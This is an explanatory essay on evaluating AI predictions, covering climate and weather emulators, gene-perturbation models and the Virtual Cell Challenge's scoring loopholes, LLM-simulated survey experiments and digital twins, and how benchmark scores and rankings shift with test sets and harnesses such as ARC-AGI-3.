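Training on the extra climates helped a great deal. Unlike the version of ACE2 trained only on the historical record, ACE2-SOM warmed the land more than the sea. Its map of surface warming had an error of less than 0.6 °C, about 25% smaller than that of a coarser version of the parent simulation. When Clark and colleagues averaged the results over areas about 400 km across, the heaviest daily rainfall increased by about 20%, as it did in the parent simulation. On the model's own finer grid, the rarest downpours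 did not happen often enough.

ACE2-SOM was not trained on three times the present carbon dioxide level, but it was trained on two and four times that level. Warming increases roughly with the logarithm of carbon dioxide, so the warming at three times the present level should fall about 58% of the way between the warming at two and four times. A weighted average of the two training maps would therefore be a natural baseline. Clark and colleagues compared ACE2-SOM only with the coarser physics-based model and deliberately left out simpler statistical methods, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy comes from more than interpolation.

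The model was less accurate at simulating a climate that was still changing. In one test, carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year for 70 years. Surface temperature and rain stayed close to the parent model's, but the stratosphere, which should have cooled steadily, cooled too slowly and then abruptly. Clark and colleagues suspect that the model had linked ranges of carbon dioxide to particular states of the stratosphere, because its training data included only three carbon dioxide levels.

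In another test, carbon dioxide was quadrupled all at once. The parent model's atmosphere took years to warm, while ACE2-SOM's moved rapidly towards the temperatures of a settled climate with four times the carbon dioxide. Far too little energy had entered the atmosphere to heat it that fast. ACE2-SOM's final warming was the right size, so a comparison of only the last years would have missed this error. Its ocean layer warmed at about the right speed, but only because large errors in the heat reaching and leaving it nearly cancelled.

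A magnitude result for a changing climate therefore needs to be reported with the time it applies to. A planner could use ACE2-SOM, within the range of its training, to estimate the eventual warming, but not the warming three years after a sudden change. The test also provides little evidence about the poles, because Clark and colleagues kept the sea ice fixed in both the parent model and the AI model.

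### Drift towards the training climate

AI weather models, which forecast days instead of decades, can also drift towards the climate they were trained on. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*. They started forecasts from simulated weather in pre-industrial, present-day and 2.9 °C warmer climates. All three AI models they tested forecast day-to-day weather patterns skilfully in every climate. But in the warmer climate, forecasts from two of the models became too cold on average, and in the pre-industrial climate, forecasts from two became too warm.

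The error changes sign because it is always towards the training climate, so adding a fixed amount to every forecast would fix one case and make the other worse. Such a drift can escape notice in training because the error added at each step is small. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model's forecast drifts 0.5% of the way towards its training climate at each six-hour step. In a world 2.9 °C warmer than that climate, the first step introduces an error of only 0.015 °C, much smaller than ordinary forecast errors. After ten days, or 40 steps, the forecast is about 0.5 °C too cold.

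This can also happen when models forecast or simulate the recent climate. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined winter land temperatures in forecasts for 2020–2025 from two AI weather models, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, and in ACE2's simulation of 1996–2010. All three models were too cold, and their average temperatures resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. In the two weather models, the cold bias was largest for the hottest predicted temperatures.

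Most of the models that Henn and colleagues tested were also too cold in 2015–2024, even though they received the correct sea temperatures throughout. When Zhang raised the sea temperature by 2 °C in cBottle, the air over the sea warmed by less than 2 °C. Zhang compares this with the cold bias of the weather models.

### Why a record tests magnitude

A record is a value beyond anything previously observed at a place. If a model is trained on those earlier observations, its training data contain no such value for that place. Forecasting a record also tests magnitude, because the forecast has to exceed the old record. A forecast with the right place and day still fails if its value is too low.

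Suppose a town normally reaches 30 °C in July, its record is 40 °C, and a heatwave will bring 41.5 °C. A model that predicts the heatwave on the right day, but with only 85% of the departure from normal, forecasts 39.8 °C. The 1.7 °C error might look acceptable in an average score, but the forecast is below the existing record, so it gives no warning that the record will be broken.

In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the physics-based forecasts of the European weather centre ECMWF. The AI models had larger errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the errors were larger when the event broke the old record by a wider margin. In both cases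 the forecasts erred towards the range of the training data. A cold drift alone can't explain this, because it would have made forecasts of cold records too cold.

Testing a model only on events that turned out to be extreme puts even a well-calibrated model at a disadvantage, as with the river forecasts that were too low at high water. Comparing the AI models with a physics-based model on the same events reduces this problem. Counting the records each model predicts over all days avoids the problem, and the AI models predicted too few records by this measure as well. The tested models each make a single forecast and damp uncertain features. Newer models that produce an ensemble or use a different training loss may do better, but they need the same test.

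### Storms stronger than those in training

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* examines whether a model can predict a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet on data without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, then tested them on category 5 storms, the strongest class. These versions couldn't forecast the storms accurately, so they hadn't learned from weaker cyclones how strong a cyclone can get.

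A model trained without strong storms from one ocean basin, but with those from other basins, still had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because it transferred what it had learned about strong cyclones elsewhere. The training data may therefore include events similar to a local record, and evaluators should check all of it for them.

Forecasts of the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 support this distinction. A second study by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), *Predicting beyond training data via extrapolation versus translocation*, found that the storm brought twice as much rain as any in the region's training data. GraphCast still forecast it accurately eight days ahead, while FuXi predicted the storm but underestimated the rain. The researchers attribute GraphCast's success to its training on similar or stronger storms in other regions and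 found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker ones.

In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2024) compared four AI models with physics-based forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which struck north-west Europe in November 2023. The AI models accurately predicted the storm's large-scale structure, including the position of its main cloud mass and the shape of its warm sector, but all four underestimated its peak winds. Wind damage rises steeply with speed, so a small error in wind speed can cause a large error in predicted damage. If damage grows with the cube of wind speed, forecasting wind speed 10% too low underestimates damage by 27%.

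AI models can also make storms too strong. Chen and colleagues started NeuralGCM from the observed weather at the beginning of 526 winter storms over the western North Pacific. For the first four days, its average map of air pressure patterns at mid-height in the atmosphere had a correlation above 0.8 with the observed map. But by the third day, the storms were 50 to 63% too strong and too large. A forecaster who strengthened NeuralGCM's winds because AI models had underestimated those in Storm Ciarán would make its error worse.

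## AI predictions of gene changes and of survey experiments

Models can also predict patterns that aren't maps. When biologists switch off one gene in a cell, the activity of thousands of other genes can change, and a prediction of those changes can be right or wrong in direction, order, shape and size. The same is true of a prediction of how much each message in a survey changes people's opinions.

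In a typical gene experiment, biologists use CRISPR, a tool that can silence or activate a chosen gene, to alter a different gene in each group of cells. They measure the expression of thousands of genes in every cell. To calculate the response to each alteration, or perturbation, they average the cells that received it and subtract the average of unaltered control cells. Expression is usually on a logarithmic scale, so the response measures proportional change. A gene whose expression doubles gets the same value whether its expression was high or low before.

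Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million possible pairs. No laboratory can test them all, so a model that could predict the response to an untested perturbation would be very useful.

### Deep models and simple sums

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five were foundation models, which are trained on expression data from millions of cells before being adapted to a particular task. Three of those five were not designed to predict the effects of perturbations, so the researchers added a linear step to convert their output into expression values.

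The first test used a dataset in which biologists had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits. Their main baseline just adds up the two single responses:

response to A and B together = response to A + response to B

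This baseline uses no data on pairs, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error. The error score was the distance between predicted and observed expression, which mixes pattern and magnitude. Correlating the predicted and observed responses, which ignores a uniform error in size, gave the same overall result. Predicting changes that were too weak therefore does not fully explain the models' failure.

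The additive baseline can't predict interactions, where activating a pair of genes has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. For example, if activating gene A raises some gene's expression by 1 unit and activating gene B raises it by 2, the expected sum is 3. The interaction is buffering if activating both raises it by only 2, and synergistic if activating both raises it by 4. Finding interactions would be a good reason to use a complex model, but none of the deep models found them better than a baseline that predicted no change for every pair.

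The deep models mostly predicted buffering and rarely predicted synergy. Damping alone could produce this result. A model that predicts half of every expected sum would give 1.5 instead of 3 in the example, and the analysis would count that as buffering even though the model has no information about how A and B interact. The predictions also show damping directly. For most genes, three models' predictions didn't vary from one perturbation to another, and two others' varied considerably less than the real responses.

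The second test was closer to the original goal, because the models had to predict the effects of silencing a gene that was never perturbed in training. None of the deep models consistently beat a small linear model, or even a baseline that always predicted the average expression over the training perturbations. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had asked the models' developers to review their code, so the poor results are less likely to come from using the models badly. But they tested the models on only four datasets, all from cancer cells. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, also found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep models.

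### A change that every perturbation causes

In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) found that one fixed prediction can do well for hundreds of different genes because of what the perturbations have in common. They compared three models with the average of all perturbed training cells on ten datasets. On every dataset, the average had the highest correlation between predicted and real responses over all genes.

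Perturbed cells often differ from control cells in the same way whichever gene was altered. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, an early phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of control cells. Viñas Torné and colleagues attribute this to damaged chromosomes, because cells of this type tend to stop dividing when their chromosomes become unstable. In other datasets, the biologists had chosen genes involved in related processes, so similar responses were to be expected.

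An invented example with six genes shows how much a shared change can inflate a correlation. Every perturbation changes the first four genes by +2, +2, −2 and −2. The perturbation of interest also changes the last two by +1 and −1, and only these two changes are specific to it.

| Prediction | Values | Correlation with the real response | Correlation after subtracting the shared change |
|---|---|---|---|
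| Shared change only | +2, +2, −2, −2, 0, 0 | 0.94 | undefined |
| Specific part reversed | +2, +2, −2, −2, −1, +1 | 0.78 | −1 |
| Everything right | +2, +2, −2, −2, +1, −1 | 1 | 1 |

The second prediction gets the specific part exactly backwards and still scores 0.78. In general, if the shared change and the specific part are uncorrelated, predicting only the shared change gives

correlation = √(share of the response's variance that is shared)

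If half of the variance is shared, a model with no specific knowledge scores 0.71. Subtracting the control cells doesn't help, because the shared change is part of the response. Evaluators also have to subtract the average perturbed response, which they should estimate from the training data so that the correction doesn't use the test data.

Viñas Torné and colleagues measured how closely each perturbation's response pointed in the same direction as the average response. The alignment was strong in two of the most widely used datasets and much weaker in three datasets from a single source. In those three, scGPT, one of the deep models, beat the average on the 20 genes that changed most, as expected if the average predicts well because it captures changes that perturbations share. When Viñas Torné and colleagues focused their evaluation on the changes specific to each perturbation, they found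 that some models could partly recover the effects of perturbing groups of genes with related functions. They still consider predicting unseen perturbations much harder than the usual scores suggest.

### Whether the scores were fair to the deep models

Defenders of deep models reply that the common scores are poorly calibrated, meaning that they can't tell a good prediction from an uninformative one. This is a serious objection because gene measurements are noisy. Let S be the average squared size of the specific part and N the variance of the noise in the measured response. If a baseline predicts the shared change perfectly and nothing else, its mean squared error is

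error of the average = S + N

Now suppose a biologist repeats the experiment and uses the second measurement as a "prediction" of the first. Both contain noise, so

error of a repeated experiment = 2N

The real experiment scores no better than the average if N is as large as S, and worse if N is larger. A score that ranks an experiment below the average can't show whether a model could replace that experiment. Evaluators can check for this problem before they test any model by scoring a repeat of the experiment, or two halves of the same set of cells.

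*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites several newer benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do perform better, and concludes that the question is still unsettled. It recommends choosing measures to suit the intended application. That is good advice if researchers choose the measures before seeing the results, but trying many measures and keeping those on which deep models win would be another form of selection on the test data. The objection doesn't explain the models' poor performance in the test on pairs, because the additive baseline beat them using the same noisy data.

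### Three scores in the Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a biology research organization in California, began a public competition called the Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. The organizers tried to measure several aspects of a prediction at once. They silenced 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. According to one entrant, lcmchris, 150 of the silenced genes were for training. The organizers used the others for validation and the final test. More than 300 teams made final submissions.

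As Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* explains, the organizers used three scores.

| Score | What it checks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Differential expression | Whether the model names the right genes as going up or down | Mostly pattern; size affects which genes count as changed |
| Perturbation discrimination | Whether a prediction is closer to its own real response than to the responses of other perturbations | The specific pattern, but also rewards large predictions |
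| Mean absolute error | The average miss over all genes, ignoring its sign | Pattern and magnitude together |

The discrimination score handles the shared change well, because a model that predicts the same response for every perturbed gene can't distinguish between them. Its weakness is that it measures distance by adding up the absolute differences over all genes, which makes a damped prediction look like a weak perturbation.

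Suppose silencing gene X actually changes two other genes by +4 and −4, and silencing gene Y changes both by +0.5. A model makes three predictions for X that have the right pattern but differ from each other in size.

| Prediction for X | Distance to real X | Distance to real Y | Closest match | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 6 | 2 | Y (wrong) | 3 |
| +4, −4 | 0 | 8 | X (right) | 0 |
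| +10, −10 | 12 | 20 | X (right) | 6 |

The first prediction is too weak, so it matches the wrong gene. The third is two and a half times too strong but matches the right one, although its absolute error is worse than the 4 that a prediction of no change would get. Multiplying a prediction by a large number c makes every predicted change bigger than the real one, and the distance becomes

distance = c × Σ|pᵢ| − Σ sign(pᵢ) × rᵢ

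where sign(pᵢ) is +1 for a predicted increase and −1 for a decrease. The first part is the same whichever real response the prediction is compared with. Only the second part affects the match, and it depends on the predicted directions and not at all on the predicted sizes.

Team Outlier, one of the entrants, described this problem during the competition in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025). According to the organizers, the team multiplied all its predictions by scaling factors chosen to improve the discrimination score, and finished third. It chose the factors by cross-validation on the training data, so they carried over to perturbations that weren't used to choose them. The factors improved the score but did not necessarily make the sizes of the predicted changes more accurate.

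Inflating predictions usually raises the absolute error, but this rarely hurt an entry's overall score. Almost every entry already had a worse absolute error than the baseline, which predicted the average, and the rules didn't penalize entries for falling further below it. The best teams therefore concentrated on the other two scores. According to lcmchris, the discrimination score almost decided the competition by itself.

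Entrants could also manipulate the differential expression score. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, claudiachu99 describes setting the control cells' expression close to zero and submitting the ordinary average expression of control cells as the prediction for every perturbation. Genes that are always highly active then appear to have increased enormously. The competition was too far along to confirm that the trick worked on the official data, and the organizers had already blocked an earlier version. The trick works in principle because a response is calculated by comparing the prediction with the control, so lowering the control values makes the response look larger. The organizers should take the control values from their own data instead.

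Arc Institute points out that inflated predictions still needed the right pattern, so these problems don't mean that the winners succeeded only by manipulation. It reports clear progress on discrimination and on identifying the genes that change, but concludes that the models didn't yet consistently beat naive baselines on every score. The winning team combined deep learning with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. One entrant reports in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that none of the deep learning methods he tried beat a simple form of regression.

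### Changes to the scoring

During the 2025 competition, the organizers added a second award, the Generalist Prize. They ranked the 50 best entries on seven measures, including the original three, and a team from Altos Labs won with the best average rank. Absolute error counted again, because an entry with a larger error now got a worse rank. The four added measures were two rank correlations, an ordinary correlation and a measure of how well a model orders genes by their likelihood of having changed. Multiplying every predicted change by 2 leaves the correlations unchanged, so absolute error was still the main measure that penalized predictions of the wrong size, and it made up only a seventh of the result.

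Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announces a final ranking that combines six measures, because a score with few components encourages entrants to optimize for the score instead of the biology. The task is also harder, because the organizers provide no training set and entrants have to predict responses in six cell types in which they have seen no perturbations. Three cell types determine the live leaderboard, which opened in August, and the other three decide the winners. Final submissions are due on 5 November 2026.

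After the first competition, the organizers said they might use a version of the discrimination score that rescales predictions to the same overall size before comparing them. This would stop rewarding exaggeration, but the score would no longer reflect size, which would then have to be measured separately.

*Score Distributions, Not Cells* (2026) proposes a different replacement. It trains a classifier to identify which perturbation a cell received, then averages the classifier's outputs over a group of cells. On real cells, whose perturbations are known, this method identified the perturbation more reliably than the discrimination score did. But the classifier recognizes only perturbations from its training set, so it can't score predictions for new ones.

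### Predicting the results of survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups of people different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. A message's treatment effect is the average answer of people who read it minus the average answer of people who didn't. The treatment effect is a response in the same sense as before, and the messages are the items in the pattern.

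Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. They described invented participants to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, with details such as age, education, gender and party. They then gave it the experiment's message and question and asked how such a person would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the two groups' average simulated answers. These predictions correlated at 0.85 with 476 real effects. In a later version published in *Nature*, with 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants, GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts.

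GPT-4's training data may have included the results of published experiments, so a high correlation could come partly from memorization. The researchers therefore separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlations remained high, so memorization of particular results is unlikely to explain them.

The predicted effect sizes were much less accurate. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* study that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* reports that human forecasters also exaggerate.

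The obvious correction is to halve every prediction, and the earlier formulas show how much this would help. If "twice as large" means a calibration slope of 0.5, a correlation of 0.85 implies an amplitude ratio of 0.85/0.5, or 1.7. In units of the variance of the real effects, the centred error is then

1.7² + 1 − 2 × 1.7 × 0.85 = 1.00

GPT-4's uncorrected predictions have exactly the same squared error as a forecast of the same effect for every message. By that measure they would look worthless, even though they order the messages well. Halving the predictions would reduce the error to 0.28.

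Someone who only wants to choose the best of ten messages doesn't need the correction, but someone deciding how many people to recruit does, because halving the effect size quadruples the number needed. If a researcher expects an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about 400 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the real effect is 0.1, that chance falls to about 29%, and the researcher would need about 1,600 people per group to bring it back to 80%.

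Accurate rankings can also be misused. The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Someone who wanted to spread the most harmful posts would need only their ranking, so errors in the predicted size of the effects would not prevent this misuse.

### When the same correction would make things worse

A language model can underestimate an effect rather than exaggerate it. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used one to predict how changes in content affect the share of people who click on it. The real effect was a fall of about 0.12 percentage points. The model correctly predicted a fall, but of only 0.045 points, about two fifths of the real size. Halving that prediction would reduce it to less than a fifth of the real effect.

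The study also included attempts to correct the predictions with data from other tests. A linear correction, which allows a multiplier and a constant, left the predicted effect significantly too small. Two more flexible methods brought it close enough to the real effect that the remaining difference could be due to chance. But the better of the two still fell short by 0.037 points, almost a third of the real effect, so these methods improved the predictions but may not have fully corrected them.

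The multiplier for survey experiments therefore applies to a particular kind of outcome, and probably to a particular model. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked two versions of OpenAI's model to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Bickley also points out that companies can change or withdraw such models without notice, so a researcher who has estimated a correction for one version should check it again after an update. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, note that researchers still have little guidance on when such simulations support valid conclusions about people.

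AI predictions are also weak on interactions, as they were for genes. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a study in which GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, and it distorted the effect sizes.

### Digital twins of individual people

Predicting the average effect of a message doesn't require knowing how any one person will answer. Researchers have tested predictions of individual answers separately, using digital twins, which are language models that simulate a specific real person from that person's earlier answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies that compared each twin's answers with those of the person it simulates.

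The study used several measures, and each can miss a failure that another detects. Suppose four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7 with 2, 3, 5 and 6. The table shows three sets of twins, each with the correct average of 4. Accuracy, one of the study's measures, is 1 minus the ratio of the average miss to the length of the scale.

| Twins' answers | Spread relative to people | Accuracy | Correlation |
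|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 75% | undefined |
| 5, 6, 2, 3 | 1 | 50% | −0.8 |
| 3, 3.5, 4.5, 5 | 0.5 | 88% | 1 |

The first set contains no information about individuals but is 75% accurate, for the same reason that an average response did so well with genes. The second set matches the distribution of answers exactly but gets each person's answer wrong. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* therefore considers comparisons of whole distributions, which are easier to make, less informative than matched comparisons.

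*AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) reports on a study that found digital twins don't yet reproduce the views of the individuals they represent. Simulated people also tend to be too similar to each other. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* reports that language models often give less varied answers than people do and generalize poorly to new settings.

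If each twin gives its best guess about an uncertain answer, the guesses should vary less than people's real answers, so a small spread isn't always a mistake. But a researcher who treats the guesses as a sample of public opinion would see far more agreement than exists. The small spread can also distort effect sizes, because psychologists often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers. If a message moves both people and twins by 0.5 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for people and 1 for twins, the standardized effect is 0.25 for people and 0.5 for twins. The simulation would then appear to double the effect, even though it predicted the change in points correctly.

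Training language models on real answers may improve their predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. In completely new studies, their best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of real answers. This doesn't by itself show that the model predicts individuals any better.

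### What was new to each model

"Unseen" means something different in each of these tests.

| Test | What was new | What was familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of genes | The combination | Each gene's effect on its own |
| Single genes | The silenced gene | The type of cell and its response to other genes |
| Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 | The silenced gene | 150 other perturbations in the same cells |
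| Virtual Cell Challenge 2026 | The response of that type of cell | Possibly the same gene's effect in other cells |
| Survey experiments | Studies unpublished at the training cutoff | American respondents and similar earlier studies |
| Digital twins | The person's answers to new questions | The same person's earlier answers |

In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' test on single genes, the best method was a linear model that had learned from perturbations in a separate dataset, usually from a different type of cell. It consistently beat every other method, which shows how much existing perturbation data can help. For one of the three test datasets, however, the separate data came from the same type of cell. Where the two datasets silenced the same gene, the model was closer to repeating a known result than to predicting a new one. Using existing data this way is a good way to make predictions,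 but it doesn't test whether a model can predict the effect of perturbing a gene that nobody has perturbed anywhere.

For survey experiments, the cutoff date rules out memorization of the result, but the training data may still include similar studies. For example, an unpublished experiment on a vaccination message may closely resemble ten published ones. The 469 effects also aren't independent, because they come from only 70 experiments, and messages in the same experiment often share a control group. If that group happens to give unusually low answers, all the effects measured against it look too large. To estimate the uncertainty in the correlation, evaluators should resample whole experiments instead of single effects.

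Pooling experiments can also inflate the correlation, as it did with the two islands. A model might correctly predict that opinions on an obscure policy are easier to change than opinions on abortion, and so get a high pooled correlation, without being able to predict which of two messages about the same policy works better. A megastudy, which compares many treatments for the same purpose, is a fairer test of that ability. The *Nature* study included 15 megastudies, with 606 effects, and GPT-4's correlations were lower on them, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. Some of the megastudies measured behaviour in the field instead of survey answers, so pooling may not be the only reason for the lower correlations. A campaign choosing between messages on one topic should still rely on the correlation within a study, not the 0.85.

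## Rankings and scores of AI systems when the test changes

A test score for an AI system is also a prediction, because someone who reads that a model answered 90% of test questions correctly usually wants to know how well it will do on other questions or with real users. The pattern is which system does better or which behaviour becomes more common, and the magnitude is the accuracy or rate itself. A harder test can lower every system's score without changing their ranking.

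### Rebuilt test sets

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image-recognition models. After so many comparisons on the same images, the best models might do well only on that test set. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting new test images with a procedure close to the original one. On the version of the new set that most closely matched the original, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

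On an easier version of the test, the 11 best models scored only 0.5 to 0.8 points lower when an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses. No model moved more than one place, and the rank correlation was 0.96. The models that swapped places had differed by at most 0.1 points on the original test, which is less than the uncertainty in their scores, so the swaps are not evidence of a real change in order.

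The same relation appears well beyond ImageNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that accuracy before and after a shift correlated strongly for tasks such as classifying satellite images and identifying wildlife. The relation held across types of model, amounts of training data and lengths of training. In its simplest form it is a straight line:

accuracy after the shift = α + β × accuracy before the shift

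If a model's accuracy after a shift equals α plus β times its accuracy before, any positive β keeps the models in the same order. Predicting the accuracy itself requires both α and β, which evaluators can only estimate by testing several models under the new condition. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90% before the shift and 50, 65 and 80% after it. Then β is 1.5 and α is −55 points, so a fourth model that scored 85% before should score 72.5% after. Someone who knew the three new scores and that the order would stay the same, but not the equation, could only predict a score between 65 and 80%. This line can't hold at every accuracy, since it predicts −10% for a model that starts at 30%. Fitting it on a scale such as log-odds avoids that.

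Two models with similar accuracy can swap ranks after a shift even if accuracies before and after it are strongly correlated across many models. Suppose the accuracies of a large group range evenly from 50 to 95%, and the shift moves each model up or down at random by about 1 point. The correlation is about 0.997, but two models that were half a point apart will swap places about 36% of the time.

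Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the linear relation, with weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of small photographs and for a set of tissue images. They propose a theory in which the strength of the relation depends on how the shift changes the way the input features vary together.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet scores don't reliably carry over to other image tests, but that models with higher ImageNet scores also tend to do better on those tests. It cites Salaudeen and Hardt's argument that rankings are enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress. That seems right, because tracking progress only requires knowing whether a new method is better than the last one. A company that can tolerate no more than 5% errors also needs to know how accurate the model is.

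### Why scores fall

A drop in accuracy can have several causes, which need different remedies. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the drop into three parts. In their example, a model trained on data from West Virginia predicts from demographic details whether someone has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland.

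The method compares the two states in steps. Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict which state a person comes from. They treat people it can't confidently assign to either state as the kinds of people found in both. The first and last values in the table are theirs, and the two in the middle are invented.

| People | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everyone in West Virginia | 70% |
| Shared kinds of people, in West Virginia | 68% |
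| Shared kinds of people, in Maryland | 63% |
| Everyone in Maryland | 61% |

The first drop, of 2 points, would mean that Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia. Giving such people more weight in training may help. The second drop, of 5 points, would mean that similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, so developers would need new data from Maryland or additional inputs. The last 2 points would come from people who are rare or absent in West Virginia, and developers would need to collect data on them.

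A larger share of hard cases will probably lower most models' scores together. Changes in the features or people in the test are more likely to change their ranking, because models rely on different features and generalize differently to unfamiliar people.

### Orders that hold only on average

Models can keep the same ranking by overall score even when their ranking reverses within one group of test items. Suppose three models identify animals in photographs, and the more accurate ones rely partly on the background, such as the grass behind a cow. In the new test, 10% of the photographs show animals in unusual surroundings. The more accurate models could do worse on those photographs and still score higher overall.

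| Model | Original test | New test, usual surroundings | New test, unusual surroundings | New test, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80% | 78% | 60% | 76.2% |
| F | 85% | 84% | 50% | 80.6% |
| G | 90% | 90% | 40% | 85.0% |

Model E is probably the best choice for identifying animals in zoos, even though it comes last overall and the overall ranking seems to have carried over perfectly when the test changed.

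Averaging over tests can hide a similar problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings of language models with those in HELM, a public collection of test results. The average rank correlation was 0.74 for ten benchmarks but only 0.25 for four others, which required a model to write out an answer that matched the correct label exactly. HELM's prompts included worked examples and the study's didn't, so the correlation was probably low because some models gave their answers in a different format. The average over all 14 benchmarks is 0.60, which would suggest moderate agreement throughout. All of these averages are rough because the comparison covered only three models, and a single swap between neighbours in a ranking of three lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

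A high rank correlation can also be too easy to achieve. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) examines methods for predicting which pretrained image model will work best on a new dataset. In the standard benchmark for these methods, one model came first on eight of the ten datasets. Ranking the models in the same order for every dataset therefore scored 0.91 on a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top places, while the best of the methods scored 0.57. Like the average response in gene experiments, this fixed ranking reflects what the datasets have in common. For AI systems, a sensible baseline is to assume that the newer or larger model is always better.

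*SHELF* (2026) defines agreement more carefully. It ranks embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for software to compare, on an artificial set of library records. In early results for sorting texts by subject, the ranking correlated at 0.88 and 0.78 with rankings on two collections of real texts. The researchers then set a rule before trying three other kinds of task. A task passes if the correlation is at least 0.6 and its uncertainty range excludes zero, and at least three of the four tasks must pass on both collections. They calculated the uncertainty by resampling the models instead of the texts, which is right when the claim is that the order would also hold for other models.

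### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Scores can change a great deal even when the model and the tasks stay the same. On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. The two sets were produced with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the games and determines what the model can remember between moves.

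According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
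| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The order of the reasoning settings also changes. "Max" scores highest on the Standard harness and "high" scores highest with the adapter, while "none" beats "low" only on the Standard harness. But the order with the adapter means little, because all six scores there are within 3.2 points of each other and close to the maximum possible. Raising the effort from low to max adds 45 points on the Standard harness and 0.6 with the adapter.

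The percentages are not shares of games solved. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that solves a level with twice as many actions as the human comparison gets 25%. If better memory cuts that to 1.4 times as many, the score doubles to 51%. A difference in score can therefore exaggerate a difference in efficiency.

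ARC Prize's comparison gives an adapter score only for Astra, so it is harder to tell whether the order of models changed. No other model could beat Astra's 99.9% by more than 0.1 points, but the order below it could differ. On the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

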